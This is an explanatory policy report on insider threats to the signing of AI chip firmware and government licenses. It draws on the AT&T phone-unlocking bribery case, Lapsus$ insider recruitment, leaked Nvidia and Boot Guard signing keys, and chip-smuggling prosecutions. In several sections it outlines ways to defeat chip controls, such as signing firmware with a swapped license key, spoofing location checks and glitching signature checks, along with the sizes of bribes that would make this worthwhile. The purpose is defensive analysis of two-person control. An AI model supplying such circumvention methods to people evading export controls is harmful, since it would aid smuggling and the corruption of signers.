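# Insider threats and two-person control over the signing of AI chip firmware and licenses

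## What can a chipmaker's signing staff authorize, and how could one of them misuse it?

AI chips are the processors used to train and run large AI models. Nvidia designs most of those in data centers, and the United States restricts which countries may buy the best of them. An AI chip typically starts only if its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries the maker's digital signature. Some researchers want to go further and build chips that stop working without a signed, unexpired license from a government. Both arrangements depend on a fairly small number of people with signing authority, the power to produce signatures that chips will accept. An insider, someone who misuses legitimate access, could bypass these controls without breaking any cryptography. The traditional defense is to arrange the work so that nobody can complete it alone.

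Licensing schemes for AI chips are still mostly proposals, so most of the evidence about how insiders behave, and how well shared control restrains them, comes from companies that vouch for websites' identities, telephone companies, banks and nuclear forces. These cases are only partly comparable to chip signing, and how comparable they are depends on exactly what a chip checks and who can satisfy that check.

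### Signatures, start-up checks and the device that holds the key

A digital signature scheme uses two linked numbers, a signing key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that goes to everyone who needs to check signatures. To sign a file, a computer first reduces it to a short value called a hash, which changes unpredictably if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file, but nobody can feasibly produce a new valid signature from the public key alone.

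RSA is a widely used signature scheme. In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret exponent is 7. If the file's hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A checker computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone altered the file so that its hash became 5, the check would fail. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret exponent, so real keys use a number of 600 digits or more, which nobody knows how to factor.

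A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the key signed exactly these bytes, but not that they had permission to do so.

Chips check the firmware's signature at start-up, in a procedure known as secure boot. At the factory, the maker stores its public key, or a hash of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the power comes on, a small piece of permanent code reads the firmware from storage, computes its hash and checks the signature. If the check fails, the chip does not start. The chip also keeps a counter that can only go up, usually called a ratchet, and rejects firmware whose version number is below the counter's value, so that an owner cannot go back to a release with a known vulnerability.

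Companies commonly keep an important signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without revealing it. The HSM generates the key internally and returns a signature when authorized staff or software send it a hash. Many models erase their memory if somebody opens the case. An employee therefore cannot normally copy the key and take it away, although the key is more exposed in backups and during the session in which the company first creates it. But the device does not inspect the firmware it signs. It receives only a hash of perhaps 32 bytes, and nobody can tell from a hash whether the firmware is a bug fix or a version with the license check removed. The company therefore still has to decide who can get the device to sign.

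### A license to run, step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a chipmaker could add licensing to chips through a firmware update alone. Under this scheme, which Petrie takes from earlier proposals and calls offline licensing, a chip counts its own work and halts when it has used up the amount a regulator allowed, without needing a live connection.

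Each operating license is a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a license number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The regulator signs the file. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. After the chip passes secure boot, it looks for a license in its memory and makes four checks.

1. The chip identity in the license must match its own.
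2. The license number must be higher than that of any license it has used before.
3. The allowance must be a reasonable number (a negative one fails).
4. The signature must fit the license and the regulator's public key, which the chip reads from its firmware.

If all four succeed, the chip stores the license number in protected memory, adds the allowance to a meter and starts computing. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it finds none, it stays halted and displays a request for more. Any unused allowance is lost when the owner switches the chip off.

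Several design details affect how much harm one bad signature could do. Petrie names no upper limit for a "reasonable" allowance, so unless the firmware sets one, a single license with an enormous allowance would keep a chip running for as long as the power stayed on. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of protected memory for recording used licenses, and suggests issuing fewer licenses with larger allowances, which makes each one more valuable to someone trying to cheat. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie offers a variant in which the chip generates a new request containing random data each time it starts, and the regulator's key signs the reply immediately if the chip is on an approved list. This prevents the reuse of old licenses, but it also means that the key signs automatically, without anyone reviewing individual requests.

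### Why the firmware key matters more than the license key

In this design, the regulator holds the license key and the chipmaker holds the firmware key. Petrie prefers this split because a chipmaker that refused licenses to its own customers would get bad publicity, which gives it a conflict of interest. The chipmaker might run the servers that deliver licenses, but it would have no say in who gets them.

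Even when a regulator holds the license key, the chipmaker's employees could still bypass licensing, because the chipmaker signs the firmware that determines which license key the chip trusts. Anyone who can get firmware signed can replace the regulator's public key with their own and then issue themselves licenses indefinitely. They could also delete the license check, or keep it but supply a meter that never counts down. The license key, by contrast, does not let its holder change the firmware.

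The two kinds of misuse also differ in scale. An improper license gives one chip one allowance of use. A copied license key is much worse because the thief can make licenses for any chip, though the chipmaker can respond by releasing firmware with a new public key. One improper firmware image can run on every chip of the model it was made for, and it never needs renewing.

The ratchet offers limited protection here. Petrie points out that if a signed release turns out to have a vulnerability, owners of chips last updated before that release could exploit it indefinitely, because the chips' counters still permit it. A corrected version that also raises the counter helps only if the owner installs it, and someone who has paid for malicious firmware will not.

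Petrie warns, without elaborating, that an attacker could steal the firmware key, or could get an employee of the chipmaker to add a backdoor or create a modified version. To protect the license key, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a quorum such as two-thirds of them. For the firmware key, which is more powerful, Petrie asks only that the manufacturer keep it secure.

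Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100, a widely used AI chip, already has secure boot and rollback protection, though it is unclear how much spare protected memory it has. So the firmware key and its risks exist today, whether or not licensing is adopted.

### From request to chip

Suppose a data-center operator with 10,000 chips wants licenses for the coming month. Under Petrie's scheme, the operator collects the chips' identities and sends them to the regulator by email or through a web portal, perhaps with a statement of who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. An official checks the application and approves it. Software then builds 10,000 license files, which are signed with the regulator's key, and the chipmaker's servers pass them on to the operator.

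Abuse at the approval stage takes the least technical skill. An official could approve a front company, or add the identities of 500 smuggled chips to an honest customer's list, and the resulting licenses would be technically genuine. Whoever prepares the files could do the same after approval by inserting extra entries or raising the allowances. An administrator of the HSM could submit files that no customer requested and, if the configuration allows the key to be exported, could copy the key and sign files elsewhere. Delivery staff have the fewest opportunities for misuse because each license fits only one chip. Diverting a batch to other machines would achieve nothing, but withholding it would stop the customer's chips.

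A firmware release involves more people. Chipmakers publish little about their procedures, so the steps described here follow the common pattern at software companies. An engineer proposes a change, such as a fix for memory errors. Colleagues review the code and a release manager approves it. A build server translates the approved source code into the binary image that the chip will run. A release engineer sends the hash of that image to the HSM for signing, and the company publishes the signed image for owners to install.

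An engineer can hide a flaw in code before colleagues review it. The build server's administrator can swap the image after the build, so that the reviewers approve one program and the HSM signs another. A release engineer could sign an image that never goes through the process and give it privately to one buyer. Outsiders are less likely to catch this last misuse, because thousands of customers and security researchers may examine a public release, whereas a private image might never leave the buyer's data center.

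In either case, the signing log could expose the insider. An auditor would naturally look for entries that match no approved application or published release, so an insider who plans ahead will try to delete or falsify the entry, or sign on equipment that keeps no log. If the person who signs also administers the log, little prevents them from altering it.

The chip detects none of this because it checks only the signature and a few numbers. The steps that make a signature legitimate happen earlier, in offices and on servers.

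### Insiders, and rules against acting alone

An insider who improperly signs firmware or a license may be rogue, bribed, coerced or deceived. A rogue insider acts on their own initiative, out of grievance, conviction or greed. A bribed insider acts for an outsider's money, and the size of the bribe presumably depends partly on what unlicensed computing is worth to the buyer. A coerced insider acts because someone has threatened them or a relative. A deceived insider signs in good faith after someone has forged an approval, impersonated a manager or substituted a file.

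No single precaution deals with all four. Background checks may catch someone with large debts or a history of fraud, but they can't identify someone who will later be tricked. Logs will show what a deceived employee did, but a rogue employee has reason to delete entries. A coerced employee may welcome a rule that makes it impossible to comply alone, because they can then truthfully say so to the person threatening them.

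Three related rules are meant to keep any one person from carrying out the decisive act alone. Two-person integrity means nobody is ever alone with a sensitive item or able to complete a sensitive act alone. Dual control, the form that banks and key managers use, requires two people to act together to complete an operation. For example, each may have to present a smart card before an HSM will sign. Separation of duties assigns the steps of a process, such as requesting, approving, signing and auditing, to different people.

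Each of the three rules has a gap. Two people who jointly unlock an HSM may not be able to tell from the hash which image they are signing, so a swapped image would get past both. Separating the approver from the signer would catch that swap only if the signer compares the hash with one the approver recorded independently. All three rules also assume that the second person is not colluding with the first.

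### What exists in December 2026

No government requires an AI chip to hold an operating license of Petrie's kind, and policy has moved toward reporting where chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location verification and offline licensing as separate mechanisms. The distinction matters a good deal for insider threats because an official must decide how to act on the evidence in a location report, whereas a chip that needs a license stops automatically without a valid one.

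Nvidia introduced a reporting tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs (the type of processor most AI work runs on). The company will now require "neoclouds" (firms whose main business is renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use it.

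Congress is close to writing something similar into law. The Chip Security Act left the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that it would require $12 million in spending through 2031. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed and that the full package was due within days.

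*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered for the House defense bill on June 28, would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that reveals illegal diversion. This is a recent public version of the wording, and negotiators may have changed it since. The term is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and "ping-based" checks, in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place and the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

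This text does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but on a plain reading it does not ban one either. It also directs Commerce to study ways of preventing unauthorized use and lets it require enhanced mechanisms later. An earlier draft seems to have been firmer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it as prohibiting any feature that could disable functionality without due process.

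Before the act's introduction in May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, now a cosponsor, told Reuters that he planned a bill with two parts, one to track chips and one to prevent them from booting without a proper license under export controls. The June 2026 text requires only the tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected even to that, calling the requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it.

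If a location check relies on a report from the chip's firmware, an insider who can sign altered firmware can make that report false. For example, if the firmware can access the chip's identity key, an altered version could send the key to a computer in an approved country, which would then answer the location pings in the chip's place. Of the listed options, only on-site audits avoid this problem, because an inspector can count the chips in a rack without relying on their firmware.

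### Nvidia's objection to off-switches

In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against built-in controls in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber writes that kill switches and backdoors "create single points of failure", whereas good security layers several safeguards so that no one weakness can bring down a system. His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read the messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. He accepts features like a phone's remote wipe, because they are optional and the user controls them.

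Of the licensing proposals, Petrie's comes closest to answering Reber's post, though it was written earlier. It suggests requiring two-thirds of a group of regulators to sign each license, so that there is no single license key to steal or single official to corrupt. The mechanism also differs somewhat from the switch Reber describes, because nobody sends the chip a command to stop and the owner can see when the allowance will run out. That answers the complaint about secrecy but does less to answer the one about dependence, since a regulator that refuses to issue licenses, or whose systems fail for long enough, still stops honest customers' machines. Other replies to industry address different issues. The Center for AI Safety, for example, defends location checks by pointing to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

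Secure boot already gives Nvidia's chips a central weakness of the kind Reber warns about in his post, so his argument proves less than it seems to. Even without a licensing law, whoever can misuse the firmware key could sign an image that disables a chip or spies on its owner. Licensing would add a second set of keys and an issuing office that could fail or be corrupted. It would also give smugglers a much stronger reason to target the people who sign firmware. Those people can offer smugglers comparatively little now, because a smuggled chip already runs on the official release.

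## What is an unauthorized license worth, and what would a bribe cost?

Starting in 2012, employees at an AT&T call center in Bothell, Washington, took bribes to unlock phones that did not qualify. This is the closest precedent for a trade in improper chip licenses. At first, the employees used their own logins to approve serial numbers that an outsider sent them, and they never broke any cryptography.

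### The AT&T unlocking scheme

AT&T sold phones below cost or on installment plans and locked them to its network so that customers would keep paying. Once a phone was unlocked, its owner could switch carriers and stop paying AT&T. According to the US Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, contacted an AT&T employee through Facebook in the summer of 2012 under the name Frank Zhang. He offered large sums for secret unlocks and asked the employee to recruit colleagues. He told his recruits to set up fake businesses, open bank accounts for them and write an invoice for every deposit, so that the bribes would look like payment for real services.

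According to the indictment, as summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019), Fahd also paid some early recruits to identify other employees who might take money. He sent the recruits batches of IMEI numbers (the serial numbers that identify phones), and they unlocked the phones.

In the spring of 2013, AT&T introduced a new system that made unauthorized unlocks harder and fired some of the people involved. Fahd responded by hiring a software developer. His remaining contacts described AT&T's systems and procedures to him, then installed malware that captured their colleagues' passwords. A later version let Fahd unlock phones himself from Pakistan. After that, he needed insiders only to install the software and keep it running, so the number of unlocks no longer depended on how fast a bribed clerk could work.

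The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* explains how AT&T discovered Fahd's bribery scheme. Its engineers noticed an unusually large number of unlocks coming from Bothell. In 2015, an internal investigation led the company to fire and sue several employees. The investigation also found SwiftUnlocks, a website where Fahd sold unlocks to the public. Police arrested him in Hong Kong in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2021.

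AT&T counted 1,900,033 fraudulently unlocked phones and $201,497,430.94 in lost payments. The Record, citing court documents, reports more than $1 million in bribes. That comes to at least 53 cents in bribes and about $106 in losses per phone, or roughly one dollar of bribes for every $200 of losses. The ratio is rough because the bribe total is a minimum and AT&T's loss is not the same as Fahd's income. The bribe per phone was small because each insider could authorize so many unlocks, so the insiders didn't necessarily feel underpaid. One of them allegedly received $428,500 over five years, or about $86,000 a year.

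The phone-unlocking case is more relevant to the official who approves chip licenses than to the engineer who signs firmware, because many call-center workers could unlock phones, while few people can use a firmware key, and they probably earn much more than call-center workers. The phone scheme was worse than license fraud would be in one respect, since phones stay unlocked while licenses expire.

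### What smuggled chips sell for

The B300 is one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and US rules ban its sale to China. It usually comes in servers of eight. *倒卖B300*, an account of the resale trade in Caijing (财经杂志), gives a factory price of about $550,000 per server. Sellers in Shenzhen were asking 5.5 to 7 million yuan per server in April 2026 and more than 17 million (roughly $2.5 million) by October 10. In late November, Ferreira (2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US level, in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

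These are asking prices, and the market is full of fraud. The reseller at the center of the Caijing article spent nearly two months in Shenzhen without closing a deal, and met would-be buyers whose bank records were faked. Actual sale prices may well be lower.

Enforcement raises the premium. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 chip tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling. This is a problem for anyone designing a licensing scheme, because the better the other controls work, the more a corrupt signature is worth.

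Prosecutions give a sense of how much hardware is diverted to China. The largest involves the server maker Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. In another case, prosecutors claim that a California man smuggled $300 million of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*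 describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips, and two smaller cases in which the defendants received about $4 million and $1 million from China.

### Licenses for 10,000 smuggled chips

Suppose a smuggling ring holds 10,000 B300s in 1,250 servers, and none of the chips will run without a license. At the current factory price, $510 million buys about 930 servers, so a stockpile of this size is plausible.

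Rent is a reasonable measure of what a license is worth, because it is what people pay for a working chip over a fixed time. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese report, gives a US rent of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November. At that rate, licenses would make the following income possible:

| Chips covered | One week | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $5,200 | $63,000 |
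| 100 | $121,000 | $518,000 | $6.3 million |
| 10,000 | $12.1 million | $51.8 million | $630 million |

The ring would have to pay for electricity, cooling and staff, and some chips would sit idle, so its profit might be half of this or less. But 方 reports that rents inside China have risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November, while US rents have fallen.

How tempting a bribe is depends on how many chips one decision covers and for how long. No sensible official would risk prison to issue a one-week license for one chip, but approving 10,000 chips for a year is a single decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even though the software then signs a separate license for each chip. The main argument for short licenses and quotas is that they limit how much one decision is worth.

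Signed firmware without the license check would be worth even more, because it would permanently make a warehouse of 1,250 unusable servers work. At an asking price of $3 million each, the servers would be worth $3.75 billion, though selling so many would surely lower the price. Even at the factory price, they would be worth nearly $690 million.

If insiders sold chip licenses for half a percent of their value, as AT&T staff did with phone unlocks, a year's licenses for all 10,000 chips would cost about $3 million in bribes.

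### When does an employee refuse?

The standard economic treatment is Gary Becker and George Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which argues that employers should pay people in corruptible jobs more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they lose income if they are dismissed. The less likely they are to get caught, the higher the premium has to be. Becker and Stigler also suggested paying part of it as a pension, which a dishonest employee would forfeit.

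In a simple version, let *b* be the bribe and *p* the chance of getting caught. *W* is what the employee would lose in future pay and prospects, and *F* is the amount they would give to avoid the punishment. If the authorities confiscate the bribe whenever they catch someone, an employee who cares only about money refuses when

(1 − *p*) × *b* < *p* × (*W* + *F*)

Suppose an engineer caught taking a bribe would lose the bribe, $2 million in career earnings, and their freedom, and would pay $3 million to stay out of prison. These numbers are invented for illustration. With a 20 percent chance of getting caught, any bribe above $1.25 million is worth taking. Paying the engineer enough to double the career loss to $4 million raises that threshold only to $1.75 million. Raising the chance of detection has a much larger effect in this example. With the career loss still at $2 million, the threshold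 is $5 million at a 50 percent chance and $45 million at 90 percent.

The bribes needed look small compared with what the licenses are worth. A ring could recover a bribe of $1.25 million from one month's rent on about 240 chips. If it offered the full $51.8 million that a month of licenses for 10,000 chips could bring in, the engineer would refuse only if the chance of detection exceeded 91 percent. With detection still at 20 percent, pay would have to be high enough that the engineer had more than $200 million to lose. Good pay helps, but no company could rely on it to protect approvals this large.

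The model is too pessimistic in one way, because many people would refuse any sum and might report the briber to the police. The briber has to find someone who will accept, and a rule that requires several people to approve each signing makes that search longer and riskier.

The Super Micro case suggests the model may be too optimistic in another respect. Boing Boing's *Super Micro co-founder charged with smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI chips* reports that the co-founder, Liaw, held about $464 million of the company's shares. If the charges are true, that stake didn't deter him. A likely reason is that Becker and Stigler's premium works because misconduct puts it at risk, whereas a shareholder also gains from every extra sale, including the illegal ones. Chipmakers that want honest signers should therefore avoid tying the signers' pay to sales.

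### Buyers who are not after a profit

A smuggling ring won't pay more for a license than the chips can earn, but a government might if it wants the chips for weapons research or intelligence work. Some buyers of restricted chips already have aims other than resale, and *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) documents one group of them.

A government can also change the risks an employee weighs. Prosecutors reached Fahd only because Hong Kong arrested and extradited him, but a state can offer an insider a home in a country that won't extradite them. In the example above, removing the fear of prison lowers the smallest bribe the engineer would accept from $1.25 million to $500,000, so a state might pay less than a criminal would. A state can also threaten the engineer's family, in which case salary and pension hardly matter.

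Not every state will pay whatever price is asked. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) reports that Beijing is discouraging purchases, and 方 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward Chinese chips. If domestic chips become good enough, a corrupt license will be worth less to everyone. Until then, relying on employees to refuse bribes seems a weak defense against a determined government. It is safer to assume that somebody will accept, and to arrange the work so that one bribed employee can't sign a license alone.

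### Why smugglers don't bribe signers now

Smuggled chips already run on the official firmware, and their owners can get them repaired. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) found around a dozen companies in China repairing banned Nvidia chips, mostly H100s.

The valuable approval at present is the one that releases hardware for sale, and the alleged insider cases involve that approval. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over B300 servers sent to China, including an Nvidia manager whom they identified only as Chang. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) quotes prosecutors as calling Chang the "key figure" in authorizing the release of the chips. Seventy-four servers reached China and another 56 got no further than Taiwan. The report mentions no bribe to Chang, and the charges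 remain unproven, but this is the closest case so far to an AI-chip insider approving something the rules forbid.

Today a smuggled server is worth millions as soon as it reaches a Chinese data center, and the premium goes to the people who move it. If mandatory licensing meant the server also needed a new license every month, anyone who could supply one could demand much of that premium. This change would be gradual, because chips already running firmware without a license check would keep working until their owners updated it.

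### Cheaper ways around the rules

A buyer will not pay more for a corrupt license than the cheapest alternative costs, and some of the alternatives are cheap.

Smugglers usually rely on false papers. The Super Micro defendants allegedly forged documents to show that the front company was the real user, then set up thousands of non-working replica servers for inspectors to count. The US Department of Justice says they used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, smugglers allegedly relabeled chips and shipped them as "adapters". Sometimes a buyer with no obvious connection to China is enough. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of servers in a year, and that many of the chips reportedly went on to China. Nvidia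 says it put Megaspeed on its blocked list in 2025.

The offline licensing Petrie describes would not necessarily stop this. The license identifies a chip but doesn't record its location. A front company in Malaysia could apply every month, listing its chips' real identities but a false location, then email the license files to China. It would have to repeat the lie at every renewal and inspection, which is harder than lying once at the point of sale. Even so, a smuggling ring would probably try this before bribing anyone, and turn to bribery once a regulator had refused or exposed the front company. Location checks would make false papers harder to use, and so make bribing insiders more attractive.

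Renting computing power abroad avoids smuggling. At $7.19 an hour each, 10,000 B300s cost $51.8 million a month, and their licenses would be valid. Chinese companies rented from overseas data centers until November 19, 2026, when a US rule restricting such remote access took effect. Sellers then began offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers serving Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, which suggests the rule is having some effect. A customer can still try to rent under a false identity, and a license in the chip would not prevent this. But renting has a serious drawback for secret work, because the provider can watch the customer's usage or cut it off.

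The remaining option is to attack the chip physically. For example, an attacker might disturb the chip's power supply at the instant it checks a signature, so that it skips the check. This takes a skilled laboratory, may have to be repeated on every chip, and can destroy hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The cost for a current AI chip is hard to estimate, but a government could afford the research. If its engineers found a method that worked cheaply on every chip of a given model, the government would have little reason to bribe anyone at the chipmaker.

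The figures in the table are upper limits on a bribe. Officials' bribes may stay modest as long as a front company can get licenses by lying. They would rise toward those limits as regulators closed off the ways to get a license without a bribe.

### The employer's own interest

The pressure to approve a doubtful customer can also come from inside the company, without a bribe. BNN Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that China could be worth $50 billion to the company if it could sell competitive products there. US prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme existed "to drive sales and generate revenues".

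At least for now, Nvidia has less financial incentive to ignore smuggling than one might infer from the $50 billion figure. It collects roughly its normal price on a diverted chip, while the smugglers keep the premium. As long as demand exceeds supply, as Nvidia's then interim chief executive said it did in November, another customer would have bought the same chip. If supply exceeded demand, the company would have much more to gain from ignoring smuggling.

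Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he now believes smuggling is happening. But he said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also pointed to the company's new compliance and national security oversight posts. The Treasury Department is looking into who was responsible. According to 정, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to know whether only junior staff knew about the diversion or managers and top executives did too.

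Under a two-person rule, two employees who report to the same sales-minded executive can check each other for theft or carelessness, but they are poorly placed to refuse a license that their employer wants issued. A rule meant to stop such licenses needs at least one approver who works for a different employer.

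## How do outsiders recruit insiders, and how have hardware vendors' signing keys leaked?

Muhammad Fahd, who ran the AT&T scheme, found his first insider by writing to an employee on Facebook. Lapsus$, a loose group of extortionists that broke into dozens of companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022, advertised for insiders instead. The main public account of its methods is the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and security executives. According to the review, the group had only eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers.

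### What Lapsus$ offered employees

Lapsus$ used a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers to look for employees at companies it wanted to enter, and let followers vote on the next target. An employee could hand over a password, carry out the attackers' instructions from their own account, or just approve a login prompt. Many companies send this prompt to an employee's phone as a second check after the password. An attacker who already has the password triggers the prompt, and the bribed employee taps "approve".

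The same kind of attackers also got approvals without paying anyone, by sending prompts repeatedly, sometimes late at night, until somebody gave in. This makes bribery hard to prove, since an employee who took money can claim to have been tired or confused.

The Cyber Safety Review Board reports offers of up to $20,000 a week to telephone company employees who would perform SIM swaps. In a SIM swap, the employee moves a customer's phone number to a SIM card that the attacker controls, so the attacker receives the customer's login codes. That top offer is about twelve times what AT&T's best-documented insider averaged per week, though recruiters may not pay what they advertise. Lapsus$ also tried to access the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff through a telephone company, but failed because those accounts had extra protections.

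Some attackers have approached their targets indirectly, through contractors. In January 2022, attackers compromised the computer of a support contractor at an outsourcing firm. The firm worked for a service provider whose customers were the attackers' targets. A licensing office that hired contractors to handle applications would be exposed in the same way.

### The Nvidia breach of February 2022

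Nvidia confirmed an intrusion on February 23, 2022. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* quotes a company statement that the intruder took employee credentials and proprietary information. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen data probably included the email addresses and passwords of more than 71,000 employees. Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of data and released about 150 gigabytes. No evidence has emerged that an insider at Nvidia took part, and attackers can steal credentials without an employee's help.

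Lapsus$'s main demand was that Nvidia remove a built-in limit on how fast its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia had introduced the limit in 2021 so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. According to Venafi, which sells certificate-management software, the group wanted Nvidia to "push an update for all 30 series firmware" that removed it. Otherwise, the group would publish a folder of hardware designs. Nvidia didn't comply, and Lapsus$ then offered outside buyers a bypass for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds, though SecurityWeek describes the $1 million as a ransom for the data. Nobody has shown that the bypass worked or that anyone bought it.

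The attempt to extort Nvidia is the closest thing so far to an attack on a chip license check. The attackers tried to make the company sign the altered firmware, which suggests that they did not have the firmware key. Such extortion targets management, so a rule against one engineer signing alone would not have helped if Nvidia's executives had given in.

### Why Windows accepted expired certificates

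The data stolen from Nvidia included two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Nvidia had used them to sign Windows drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022), one certificate was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Although both had expired years before the leak, malware signed with them appeared within a day of it.

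Windows accepted drivers signed with the leaked Nvidia certificates because of an exception for old hardware. Microsoft (2016) had announced that new installations of Windows 10 would load new drivers only if Microsoft itself had signed them, but it exempted drivers signed with certificates issued before July 29, 2015. Both Nvidia certificates qualified, the second by two days. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* notes that all the malware seen at the time used the certificate that had expired in 2014. Microsoft could revoke the certificates, but this risked blocking genuine Nvidia drivers on older machines.

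Criminals kept using the certificate even after it was eventually revoked. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) describes a driver that surfaced in September 2022 with Nvidia's signature and was built to shut down security software before a ransomware attack. Microsoft began withdrawing default trust from the whole older signing program only in April 2026. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) explains that the program left driver developers to protect their own keys, which led to abuse and theft. A PC that regularly uses an old driver outside Microsoft's list of exceptions still stays in a trial mode that doesn't block the driver.

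An expiry date on a signing key has no effect unless devices enforce it, but enforcing it may disable honest customers' equipment. A chipmaker retiring a leaked firmware key would face the same tradeoff.

### Other hardware keys that leaked

Some of the other leaked keys work much more like an AI chip's firmware key than Nvidia's driver certificates do. Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot found in many PCs, uses a key hash that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. The platform key is the master key for Secure Boot, the standard system that decides which software a PC may start. Unlike the Boot Guard hash, it is stored in memory that an update can change.

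| Leak | Cause | Could the key be replaced? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia driver certificates, 2022 | Theft | Already expired, but Windows still accepted them |
| Android platform certificates, 2022 | Unknown | Yes, but Samsung apparently kept using a leaked one |
| Boot Guard keys from LCFC, 2022 | Posted online, motive unknown | Not easily on machines already sold |
| Boot Guard keys from MSI, 2023 | Theft | Not easily on machines already sold |
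| PKfail platform key, disclosed in 2024 | Carelessness | Yes, through an update |
| Boot Guard keys from Clevo, 2025 | Apparently carelessness | Not easily on machines already sold |

Android phone makers use platform certificates to sign the core of the operating system. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) reports that Google's Łukasz Siewierski found malware signed with ten of these certificates. The signatures gave the malware full system privileges without asking the user. The affected companies included Samsung, LG and the chip designer MediaTek. Vumetric's *Samsung, LG, Mediatek certificates compromised to sign Android malware* (2022) says that nobody knew whether a thief or an insider was responsible. Google advised the makers to replace the certificates and, according to CPO Magazine, said they had dealt with the problem by May 2022. But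 Vumetric's *Compromised OEM Android platform certificates used to sign malware* (2022) found that Samsung was apparently still using its leaked certificate in December.

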